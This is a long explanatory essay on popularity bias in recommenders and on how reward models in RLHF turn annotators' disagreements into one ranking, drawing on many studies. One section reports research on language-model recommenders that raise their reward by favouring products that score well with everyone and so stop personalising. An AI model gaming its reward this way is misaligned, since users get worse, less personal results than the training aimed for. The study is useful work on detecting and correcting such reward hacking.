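**Popularity bias** is recommenders' tendency to suggest popular items disproportionately often. *When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative* (Liu, Baek and Eliassi-Rad, 2023) traced one source of it to principal component analysis (PCA). PCA, a close relative of matrix factorisation, finds the patterns in a table in order of strength and keeps only the strongest.

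Researchers applied principal component analysis (PCA) to data on how often 1,867 Last.fm users had played 1,529 artists. For each artist, they counted how many patterns PCA needed to halve its initial error. The average was 78 for the most popular tenth of artists and 455 for the least popular tenth. For the Brazilian singer Claudia Leitte, PCA needed more than 1,000 patterns to get the error below 20%. A recommender that keeps 30 or 60 patterns therefore discards much of the information in its data about rarely played artists.

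PCA also handles very popular artists poorly. It predicts a user's interest in an artist by adding up what the user already plays, giving more weight to similar artists. But for a big star, one of the strongest patterns PCA finds can consist almost entirely of that star. The prediction then depends mainly on how often the user already plays the star, so it reveals little about whether someone who has never heard the star would like the music. It also leaves PCA with one fewer pattern for describing what other artists have in common.

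Liu, Baek and Eliassi-Rad developed Item-Weighted PCA to correct both problems. It gives each item a weight inversely proportional to its popularity when choosing the patterns. They hid some of each user's choices and measured the share that appeared in a list of 20 recommendations. With 32 patterns, this share was 52% higher than with ordinary PCA on the Last.fm data and 16% higher on data from MovieLens. A stronger correction, which scales all items to the same popularity first, gave worse recommendations than Item-Weighted PCA.

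The method has limits when the model can keep very few patterns. In the table of nine people, an ordinary one-pattern model chooses which group to keep by comparing 12 with 3. The model still drops C under Item-Weighted PCA, which changes the comparison to about 4.9 against 1.7. Liu, Baek and Eliassi-Rad reported recommendation quality as an average over all users. People with niche tastes probably benefited, since the method preserves more information about the items they like, but the averages don't show by how much.

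### Why small groups still need other people's data

People in a small group would often get worse predictions from a system that learned only from that group. In the MovieLens data described earlier, the average user has rated 159 of 87,585 films. A hundred people with an unusual taste would produce about 15,900 ratings, or fewer than one for every five films, so most films would have no rating from anyone in the group.

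Matrix factorisation reduces this problem by learning each film's numbers from everybody's ratings. A model with 64 patterns has to learn only 64 numbers about a new person instead of 87,585 ratings, and 159 ratings may be enough for a reasonable estimate. If the model has learned to separate slow films from fast ones using other viewers' ratings, it can infer from a few ratings that a new user likes slow films, and recommend some that nobody in the user's group has seen.

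This works only if the differences that matter to the majority also matter to the minority. In the table of nine people they don't, because the majority's ratings don't help predict who likes C. But if C were one of several niche items, the model could still use some minority members' ratings to predict others', provided that it could represent the minority's pattern in addition to the majority's.

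In *Data Mixing for Group Preference Heterogeneity in Collaborative Filtering* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Liu, Kiyohara and Dean show that the most useful extra data for a group doesn't necessarily come from the groups most like it, although the similarity assumption suggests it would. In their theoretical analysis, the best mix of data makes different classes of item as close to equally common as possible. Data from a dissimilar group could therefore be more useful than data from a similar one if the dissimilar group has rated the kinds of item missing from the target group's data.

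The experiments also suggest that losing a minority's tastes is less of a problem in larger models. In models with very few patterns, choosing which groups' data to add could improve predictions for a target group. With 64 patterns, a standard number, it did not reliably help because the differences between groups were too small. Real recommenders may therefore have enough patterns to capture the broad preferences of most groups. They could still miss individual tastes, since PCA needed many patterns to describe the least popular artists on Last.fm.

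A system can also learn from everyone without requiring everyone to fit the same few patterns. Golubovic and Allen (2026), in *Group-Aware Matrix Estimation and Latent Subspace Recovery*, propose a method that looks for simple patterns within each group's part of the table, where groups such as age bands and regions can overlap. Related groups share information but keep their own patterns. The method matched or beat the alternatives on their benchmarks, and gained most when the groups' patterns were distinct. But it needs group labels, so it can't directly help a minority that nobody has labeled.

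### Retraining on choices that the system shaped

The examples so far treat the ratings as fixed. A real recommender influences what people choose, records those choices and learns from them. Suppose the three people who like C see A at the top of their lists and open it. The system gains evidence that they like A but none about other niche items they might have preferred.

Chaney and colleagues simulated this loop with communities of 100 users. They kept the users' preferences fixed, so changes in behaviour couldn't come from changes in taste. They tested recommenders that used popularity, item descriptions, social ties or matrix factorisation, and one that recommended at random. They compared each with an ideal recommender that knew what every user would enjoy, and measured how much similar users' choices overlapped.

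When the recommenders were trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, then returned to the ideal level. When the recommenders were retrained after every round, choices rose above the ideal level of similarity under every recommender except the random one. This continued in later rounds without making users any better off.

The users who benefited least also tended to have become most like their nearest neighbours. That fits with the loop being worst for people whose tastes the model describes badly, but it doesn't prove that becoming more alike caused the loss, because a poor description of someone's tastes could cause both.

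Chaney and colleagues also point out that the loop affects how researchers compare algorithms. MovieLens uses collaborative filtering to recommend films, and researchers use its ratings to test new recommenders. MovieLens users are more likely to have rated films that collaborative filtering would suggest, so collaborative filtering is likely to do well in these tests.

A newer simulation, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), found that the effects vary widely. It started from the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 Last.fm users. The researchers tested eight recommenders, retraining each one monthly for two simulated years, and varied how often users followed the recommendations, from never to always.

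On the Amazon data, three of the recommenders, including one that used matrix factorisation, more than doubled the average overlap between customers' purchases when customers always followed the recommendations rather than never. On the Last.fm data, the largest increase was about 15%. A neighbour method that recommended items similar to a user's past choices directed some people towards niche items on both sites. Another recommender, SpectralCF, concentrated Amazon purchases on the bestsellers. When customers followed it 80% of the time instead of 20%, purchases of coffee, the most popular product, rose by 36%, while purchases of electrical outlets fell by 86%.

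Over the two years, individual users also concentrated more of their consumption on a few favourites. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this to the feedback loop. But the trend was similar however often users followed the recommendations, even when they never did, so the recommenders can't be the whole explanation. When simulated users chose for themselves, 40% of their options came from items they had often chosen before and another 40% from the most popular items, which could narrow their choices without any recommender.

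These results are averages over all users, so they don't show whether people with rare tastes lost more than others. Experiments on live platforms haven't answered this question either. Barlacchi and colleagues cite some that found people consumed a narrower range of items, and others that found people explored more while total demand became more concentrated.

### Collaborative scores as rewards for language models

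Developers have begun to use language models as recommenders, and some train them with scores from collaborative filtering. The language model reads a customer's past purchases and suggests a product. A separate collaborative-filtering model scores the suggestion for that customer, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring suggestions more likely. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* that this training can make recommendations for different customers converge on the same products, even when the scores are well personalised.

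They split each score into two parts:

$$r(u,i) = m(i) + \varepsilon(u,i)$$

The shared part, m, is product i's average score across many customers' histories. The personal part, ε, is customer u's score minus that average. Suppose shampoo averages 4 and beard oil averages 2. A customer whose personal parts are −0.5 for shampoo and +1 for beard oil has full scores of 3.5 and 3, so the full score favours shampoo even though this customer likes it less than the average customer does.

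Li and colleagues trained language models on each part separately, using Amazon data on beauty and sports products. They then counted how many different products appeared as somebody's top recommendation. The figures are for one of the two ways they encoded products as text:

| Reward used in training | Beauty: different top products | Sports: different top products |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 1,317 | 840 |
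| Full score | 837 | 169 |
| Shared part only | 32 | 15 |
| Personal part only | 1,830 | 699 |
| Personal part, rescaled for each product | 1,915 | 1,652 |

When the collaborative-filtering model ranked the beauty products itself, it produced 3,407 different top recommendations for 15,750 customers, so it didn't cause the lack of personalisation. Its list of ten included the customer's next purchase 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.3% when every customer got the same list, ranked by the shared part. For sports products the figures were 3.8% and 1.9%. This is good evidence that pooling other people's data is useful, as long as the system uses the data to tell customers apart.

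One likely reason for the narrowing is that a language model can raise its average reward by learning which products score well with everybody, without learning anything about the customer. Li and colleagues found that the number of different top products rose each time they removed more of the shared part. Their tests establish that the shared part contributes to the narrowing, but not how much.

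For beauty products, training on the full score barely changed overall accuracy, with the customer's next purchase appearing in a list of ten 8.4% of the time instead of 8.5%. But among customers whose next purchase was a moderately popular product, the success rate fell by 9% to 56% across the two datasets and two encodings. Training on the rescaled personal part instead raised that rate to 1.3 to 2.8 times the rate under the full score.

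The correction can slightly reduce accuracy, because a product's general appeal helps predict what a new customer might like. With the encoding shown in the table, the rescaled reward slightly lowered overall accuracy for beauty products, to 8.2%, but raised it from 4.2% to 4.6% for sports products. The correction also requires a score that varies from person to person. A standard RLHF reward model gives an answer the same score whoever is asking, so subtracting the shared part would leave nothing to train on.

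## What a single reward model does with disagreement

When annotators disagree, fitting a single reward model works like an election, because it turns many people's choices into one ranking. Social choice theorists, who study voting and other ways of combining preferences, have worked out which voting rule the Bradley–Terry model follows and what that rule leaves out.

### The voting rule in the Bradley–Terry model

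The Borda count ranks answers by their Borda scores, meaning how often annotators prefer each one to a random alternative. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers in the same order if it has unlimited comparisons and can give each answer any score, independently of the others.

Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Anderson and colleagues stated its connection to the Borda count in 2009.

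The proof is short. Once the scores fit the data as well as possible, nudging one answer's score up or down cannot improve the fit. Calculus shows that this is true only when the answer's average predicted chance of winning equals its actual average, which is its Borda score:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \text{average over } z \text{ of } \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(z))}}$$

Here r is the fitted score, and the average is over the answers z that annotators compared with y. The right-hand side increases with r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda score must also have a higher fitted score.

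Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Annotators compare each pair equally often.

| | Share preferring it to A | to B | to C | Borda score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 | 0 |

B gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to C. The fitted scores imply that only 42% of annotators prefer A to B, when 60% do. No set of three scores can reproduce all three win rates, so the best fit matches each option's average win rate but not the rates for individual pairs.

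### When the majority wins

A would win most ordinary elections because 60% of annotators rank it first. It also beats each of the other answers head to head, which makes it a Condorcet winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists passing over such an option as a known flaw of the Borda count. Here the minority gets its favourite answer, while the majority gets its second choice.

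The result changes if developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent AI developers do this and treat the size of the split as noise. A 60% preference for A over B is then recorded as 100%. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these labels ranks answers by their Copeland score, the number of other answers each one beats by majority vote. A beats two, B beats one and C beats none, so A ranks first.

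A also wins if nobody compares C with anything, because only the 60:40 vote between A and B is left. If A and B are equally common among the sampled answers, B wins only if C makes up more than a fifth of the sample. C is nobody's first choice, but how often it appears determines whether A or B scores higher. Near-duplicates of an answer can change the result in the same way.

The common complaint that reward models impose majority values is therefore true of only some pipelines. In this example, it is true if developers reduce the labels to majority votes or sample only A and B, but not if they keep every annotator's choice and sample all three answers equally.

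In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) tested how often sampling affects the ranking of survey responses, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different groups liked each response option, then calculated Borda scores while varying how often each option appeared in comparisons. Varying the sampling could change the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136 (9%). For half of the affected questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling between options was enough. The ranking was stable for most questions, but the preferences came from a statistical model of the survey answers, not from real comparisons.

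Borda's best-known fault is blandness. It favours answers that most people find tolerable over answers that some people love and others dislike. Shirali and colleagues give the example of three equally large groups who want a summary:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third group | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The short and long summaries each have an average value of 1.33, and the medium one averages 1. But two of the three groups mildly prefer medium to long, and two mildly prefer medium to short. If annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, medium wins narrowly, with a Borda score of 0.503 against 0.498 for each of the others.

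One of the Pew questions gave a similar result. Pew asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". With equal sampling, the third option had the highest Borda score, although Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned towards neither party each ranked it only second or third.

If a chatbot has to give everyone the same advice on a divisive subject, a bland answer that nobody strongly objects to may be the best available. But in the summary example the compromise is poor, because it leaves people less satisfied on average.

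Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. In the example with A, B and C, the 60% could make their favourite, A, win by pretending to rank B last. A's Borda score would stay at 0.60, B's would fall to 0.40, and C's would rise to 0.50.

### What comparisons leave out

In the example of the sick mother, three people (Ana, Ben and Cem) each rate the answer about keeping the job one point higher than the list of local care services. Dora rates the list three points higher, and Eva rates it two points higher. The list has the higher average rating, 4.0 against 3.6, but comparisons record only that three people chose keeping the job and two chose the list. Among the three answers that everyone rated, keeping the job has a Borda score of 0.60 and the list has 0.55, so a reward model would score keeping the job higher.

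Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case where this could do harm. A company asks students whether its college-admissions chatbot should tell them about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Most of the students are well off and would rather read about something else. If the company trains the chatbot on their choices, it will mention the grant less often, which helps most students slightly but badly hurts those who need the money to attend.

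Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. If 80% of students choose other content over the grant, the data look the same whether the other 20% care about the grant slightly or desperately. The reward model's ranking does match the ranking by average utility if people differ from the average in the same random way for every answer. That is plausible for careless mistakes, but not for a grant that matters only to students with low incomes.

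Developers can at least look for disagreement among annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer from a chatbot. A model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness judgments.

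They then trained a model that estimated a range of possible scores for each answer. When they judged answers by the bottom of this range, the harmful answer scored higher only 13% of the time. The model picked the more helpful answer to ordinary questions 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the standard model. But the method penalises any answer people disagree about, so it could make answers even blander.

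Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much average satisfaction a method can lose by relying on comparisons in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They put each person's utility for an answer on a scale from 0 to 1. A method's **distortion** is the highest average utility a model could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is highest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that people in that population get only a third of the average satisfaction possible.

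The result depends on η, a number for how closely people's choices follow their utilities. At η = 5, someone who gives one answer a utility of 1 and another a utility of 0 picks the first 99% of the time. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}}$$

This limit is about 2.5 at η = 5. The Borda count's worst case is higher than the limit but no higher than the limit's square, about 6.4.

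The limit comes from populations in which a small group cares a great deal. Suppose 20% of people give one special answer a utility of 1 and all the others 0, while the remaining 80% give the special answer 0 and all the others 0.1. At η = 5, the minority picks the special answer 99% of the time. The majority barely cares, so it picks the other answer only 62% of the time. Overall, every comparison comes out at about 50:50, so the data don't distinguish the special answer, even though its average utility is 0.20 and the others' is 0.08.

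Distortion can be far worse when developers limit how far training moves a model from its starting point, as they usually do. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's worst-case distortion can then grow exponentially with η. In their example, annotators mostly compare each of two answers with a popular third one that the starting model almost never writes. The scores of the two answers then depend mainly on how each does against the third, so the worse one can score higher. Because training can't make the third answer common, the model ends up producing the worse of the two. Nash learning, an alternative that trains directly on win rates, avoids this, and its distortion never exceeds the general limit.

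Gölz and colleagues chose these populations to be as difficult as possible, so their figures don't predict how much real users lose. But the figures do show that training on comparisons isn't guaranteed to satisfy people on average.

### Overruling a unanimous preference

If every annotator prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer has the higher Borda score. But the proof that reward models follow the Borda count assumes that each answer's score can be set independently. Real reward models have to score answers that nobody has compared, so they calculate scores from features of the text. As a result, they can fail to give the higher score to the answer that every annotator prefers.

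*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studied linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. It proved that the best-fitting model can rank two answers in the opposite order to every annotator, even if each annotator's own preferences fit such a formula. The result covers the Bradley–Terry model and most other standard ways of measuring fit.

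In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the failure with an example that needs only one annotator. In the version below, the annotator scores an answer by adding its warmth to half its detail. The reward model must learn one weight for warmth and one for detail, and the squares of its two weights must add up to 1.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Annotator's score | Fitted score |
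|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The annotator prefers P to R and R to Q. Two of the three comparisons involve P, which stands out for its detail, so the best fit has a weight of about 0.998 on detail and 0.055 on warmth. With these weights, the model predicts both choices involving P very confidently but wrongly ranks R below Q. Weights in the annotator's proportions would get all three comparisons right, but they fit worse under the Bradley–Terry formula because they predict the two choices involving P less confidently.

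When several annotators disagree about a pair, a large gap between its two scores fits some of their choices badly. This keeps the weights small without anyone having to impose a limit on them. A preference that all the annotators share can then be outweighed by larger or more frequent differences elsewhere in the data.

More flexible reward models have the same problem in principle. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it can occur with polynomial formulas of any fixed degree and with small neural networks of any fixed width. Their example for a polynomial of degree d needs d(d + 1) + 2 answers, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The example therefore needs more answers when the model is more flexible, but a chatbot can produce any number of them.

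Thousands of people rarely all agree about anything contentious, but Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the result matters more when developers replace voters with a few written principles. An answer could then score lower than another despite being more helpful and less harmful. They also prove that linear models respect unanimity if the compared pairs differ equally often in every direction and by the same amount, though such models can still overrule majorities. This suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing comparisons carefully, but real answers are unlikely to be so evenly spread.

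Taking majority votes first doesn't help. Ge and colleagues prove that any linear method that uses only the majority's choice on each pair must sometimes rank an answer above one that everybody prefers to it. They propose a rule that never does this and that fills the ranking in order of Copeland score, as far as a linear formula allows. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also describes this rule.

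*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) measured how often these failures occur in real preferences, using data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements to help groups find common ground. For each question, five people had ranked four statements. A linear Bradley–Terry model fitted to 500 of these questions reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the non-unanimous majority preferences. A method designed to avoid such reversals cut these rates to 0.4% and 1.7%.

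So a linear model could have matched nearly all the unanimous preferences, but the usual way of fitting it didn't produce that result. Some reversed majorities would probably remain even with free scores, because the Borda count can itself contradict a majority preference. The rates also measure the models' fit to rankings that people had already made, using text features fixed in advance. Developers often train the features along with the weights, which may make reversals less common.

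### Learning only from agreement

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model but follows the same Borda ranking. Shirali and colleagues asked whether any direct method could instead learn the answers with the highest average reward. They considered unusually good data, in which one person from each type of user judges every pair of answers. Even then, if there are more than three types, a direct method guaranteed to find these answers given enough data must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree.

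To see why agreement is informative, suppose one type values answer y two points more than answer z, and another values z one point more than y. People choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so they sometimes pick the answer they like less. Both types pick y in 23.7% of comparisons and both pick z in 8.7%. The ratio is about 2.72, or e¹, where the exponent is the sum of the two differences, 2 − 1. Dividing the exponent by the number of types gives the correct average difference, 0.5. This calculation doesn't use the other 67.6% of comparisons, in which the types disagree.

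This method works only because people choose inconsistently. If both types always chose the answer they preferred, they would never agree about this pair, and the method would learn nothing about it. Strong disagreements are therefore the hardest to learn from, even though a fair average matters most for them.

Shirali and colleagues tested the method on the language model Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Standard DPO agreed with the true average preference on 67.4% of test pairs, and their method agreed on 71.7%. But to build the training data, they repeatedly sampled the three types' choices for each pair until all three agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

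They suggest two more practical options. Developers could record which comparisons come from the same person, which is enough for an approximate correction. Or they could train a separate reward model for each type and average the scores, which uses all the data but requires knowing each person's type.

### How training enlarges a small lead

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one answer to another, and a reward model fits this exactly. The gap between the scores is then 0.405, the natural logarithm of 60/40, so training at strength β multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by e^(β × 0.405). If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the results are:

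| Training strength (β) | Preferred answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme version of this **preference collapse**. If developers put no limit on training, a model that maximises its score always gives the answer most annotators prefer, even if they split 51 to 49. This happens even with a perfectly accurate reward model, so better data about annotators would not prevent it.

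The result also depends on the starting model. If that model gives the preferred answer only 10% of the time, training at a strength of 5 raises the share to about 46%, so the less popular answer is still more common. A strength of 1 reproduces the annotators' split only if the starting model is equally likely to give either answer.

Training enlarges differences between scores, even when those differences don't match what most people prefer. In the example with A, B and C, 60% of annotators prefer A to B, but B's score is 0.305 higher. If the model starts out equally likely to give A or B, training at a strength of 10 leads it to give B about 95% of the time and A about 5%.

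Xiao and colleagues propose a bonus for varied answers in place of the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. In theory, the trained model then gives each answer with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the answer's reward score. They tested a version of this on two small language models, measuring how far each model's answers departed from the preferences that the reward model implied. The gap fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, where 0 would be a perfect match.

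However, a chatbot that matches the reward model may not match people. With the fitted scores for A, B and C, a chatbot that matched the model perfectly would give B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%, although 60% of annotators rank A first and nobody ranks C first. Matching is also the wrong aim for questions of fact. If 40% of annotators prefer a false answer, a chatbot should not give it 40% of the time.

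### When several answers are acceptable

Asking people to pick one of two answers can create a winner even when they would have accepted either. *Hidden Consensus* tested this in Malaysia, where people often disagree about religion, language and regional identity. The researchers used a language model to turn topics from Malaysian online discussions into questions, then used that model and two others to write three answers to each.

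One answer to each question was meant to agree, one to disagree and one to take a balanced position, though they did not always turn out that way. Three participants judged each question's answers and could accept any number of them. The final data covered 20 participants, 107 questions and 963 judgments. For 85 of the questions (79%), more than one answer had majority support, meaning that at least two of the three participants accepted it. Another 21 questions had exactly one such answer, and one had none.

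A system that kept only the most widely accepted answer would have discarded the others. For a question about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted an answer with practical workplace advice, and two also accepted one about the tension between national identity and business habits. The system would have discarded the second answer even though a majority accepted it.

Picking single winners also made support look more lopsided than it was. Answers labelled A won 57 questions, B won 36 and C won 14, but A had majority support on 79 questions, B on 80 and C on 73. Part of A's lead may come from how the researchers broke ties, because 44 of the 107 questions had no unique winner.

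The 79% figure is weaker evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they judged. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would still have had more than one answer with majority support. Participants' written reasons suggest that at least some of the discarded answers reflected coherent local views, but the 79% figure can't show how many.

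The researchers did not train a reward model, so the study shows what a single-winner rule would discard, not what RLHF does. A Bradley–Terry model would still give the runner-up a score, perhaps only slightly below the winner's. Whether a chatbot ever gave the runner-up answer would depend on how strongly its developers trained it to maximize these scores.

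## How the choice of raters and answers limits what can be learned

Before fitting a reward model, developers decide who will judge the answers and which answers those people will see. Both choices limit what the model can learn, whatever voting rule it follows. For example, the data won't contain the view that children should look after their parents if no annotator holds it, or if many annotators hold it but never see an answer that expresses it.

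### Who the annotators are

Developers use a few annotators to represent everyone who will use the model. This relies on a version of the similarity assumption, even when developers chose those annotators only because they were available.

Early datasets relied on very few people. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), 115 annotators produced HH, a widely used public dataset from Anthropic, and 28 of them supplied most of its comparisons. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, including samples matched to the British and American censuses, and linked every rating to a profile of the rater. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, then built a larger dataset, Community Alignment, with annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and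 India.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

When only one person judges each prompt, as in HH and PRISM, the data can't show whether a second person would have disagreed. Developers can only infer this from what similar people chose on other prompts.

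Instructions to annotators also differ. OpenAI asked the annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to consider how helpful, honest and harmless each answer was. Zhang and colleagues told theirs to rely only on their own opinions, not on what the company or other people might value. Disagreement among OpenAI's annotators could mean that somebody had misapplied a shared standard, whereas Zhang and colleagues wanted to record differences of opinion.

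Even a well-funded project can struggle to recruit a representative sample. Zhang and colleagues wanted the annotators in each country to match that country's generative AI users in age, gender, ethnicity and education, and their contractor paid between $28 and $90 an hour. But people over 55 needed help by video call to use the software. Annotators also had to read the instructions and explain their choices in English, whatever language they were rating. In France, half the annotators had at least some graduate education and only 6.5% had no more than secondary schooling. In India, 69% were men.

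Zhang and colleagues recruited a second wave and selected 2,215 people who roughly matched their countries' populations by age, gender and ethnicity, but couldn't match them by education. The dataset may therefore still reflect the in-group values of educated people who know English and do paid work online.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) found an early sign that training could favour the views of educated people. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, they compared language models' answers to American opinion surveys with those of different groups, scoring similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. OpenAI's davinci, which had no training on human feedback, scored 0.810 for people who had not finished high school and 0.784 for people with postgraduate education. The order was reversed for text-davinci-003, a 2022 model that OpenAI had trained on human feedback, which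 scored 0.664 and 0.703. The newer model scored lower than davinci for every educational group, but the drop was largest for the least educated. This doesn't show that the annotators' education caused the change, because the two models differed in other ways.

### How much it matters who rates

A more direct test is to train the same model on different people's ratings. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each rate five answers on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The prompts were about gender, and the answers came from a model without safety filtering, so some were offensive.

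Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they most likely describe the odds of giving a higher rating, not how far apart the groups' ratings were on the scale.

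Ali and colleagues then trained seven small language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, and found that the choice of raters changed the models slightly. Answers from models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than answers from models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives', or on white participants' instead of Black participants', raised emotional awareness scores by about 5 points.

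The toxicity scores came from another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time. "Less toxic" therefore means that GPT-4o-mini scored the answers as less toxic. Black participants might have preferred the answers of the models trained on their own group's ratings, but Ali and colleagues did not ask them.

People in the same group also disagreed with each other. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. It ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. Knowing that someone is conservative is therefore a poor way to predict how they will rate a particular answer. A sample that matches the census includes people from each group, but they may not represent the range of views within that group.

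People can also differ when they seem to want the same thing. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what the 1,500 PRISM participants wrote when asked how a chatbot should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But some who asked for truthfulness wanted sourced claims that experts agree on, while others wanted to hear every side and decide for themselves. A few wanted facts that were unpopular or that "political correctness" might suppress. On a disputed subject, people who all ask for the truth could easily choose different answers.

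Other requests conflicted directly. Of the 229 people who mentioned whether a chatbot should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Of the 162 who mentioned restrictions on what it may say, 65% wanted them and 23% objected. Many people also attached conditions that a choice between two answers does not record, for example that a chatbot should never sound human unless the user asks.

Demographics predicted some of these requests, but only weakly. People with graduate or professional degrees were about 11 percentage points more likely to ask for truthfulness, and men were 12.5 points less likely to ask for friendliness or care. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had no hypotheses in advance and treat these as patterns for others to test.

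They conclude that a single reward model is unlikely to capture such varied preferences, but they did not train one to check. The written answers averaged only 40 words, so people probably left out things they wanted but took for granted. The two researchers who coded the answers agreed only moderately on which values the answers contained.

People don't always choose answers with the qualities they ask for. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the PRISM conversations and found 12 chatbot responses that made factual claims. Nine of those responses contained at least one error, and in two cases the participant had picked the option with the most mistakes. Raters who value truthfulness can still train a model to give wrong answers if they don't notice its errors, and a more representative sample of raters would not fix that.

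### Using every rating

Once developers have several ratings of each answer, they can keep them all or reduce them to one. Ali and colleagues compared five ways of doing this by training models to be less toxic. A larger negative number means a larger reduction:

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
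| The first rater's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful information and that discarding it makes models less safe.

Part of the gain could simply come from having more data. Each answer had about three raters, so keeping every rating leaves about three times as many as keeping one per answer. The rule that required full agreement must have discarded most of the data, because raters differed on about 85% of the answers. (Even a 4 and a 5 counted as a difference.)

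Comparing the average rating with the first rater's is fairer, since both methods leave one rating per answer. The average did much better, which is good evidence that the other raters' judgments were informative. But averaging hides disagreement, and it worked almost as well as keeping every rating, so the experiment supports using everyone's ratings more strongly than it supports preserving the differences between them. It also measured only toxicity, so it can't show whether the trained models still reflected a minority's view of what counts as toxic.

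The rating scale also mattered. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 when Ali and colleagues converted the same ratings to "agree" or "disagree" and dropped the neutral ones. This fits the earlier point that simple choices lose information about how strongly people feel.

### When all the answers express the same values

Suppose Dora thinks people should move home to care for a sick parent, and a developer asks her to choose among four answers that all advise keeping a job instead of moving home. She might pick the one with the kindest tone. The data would then show her preference for kindness but not her view on family duty. In the same way, a recommender that never shows a niche item never learns who would have liked it.

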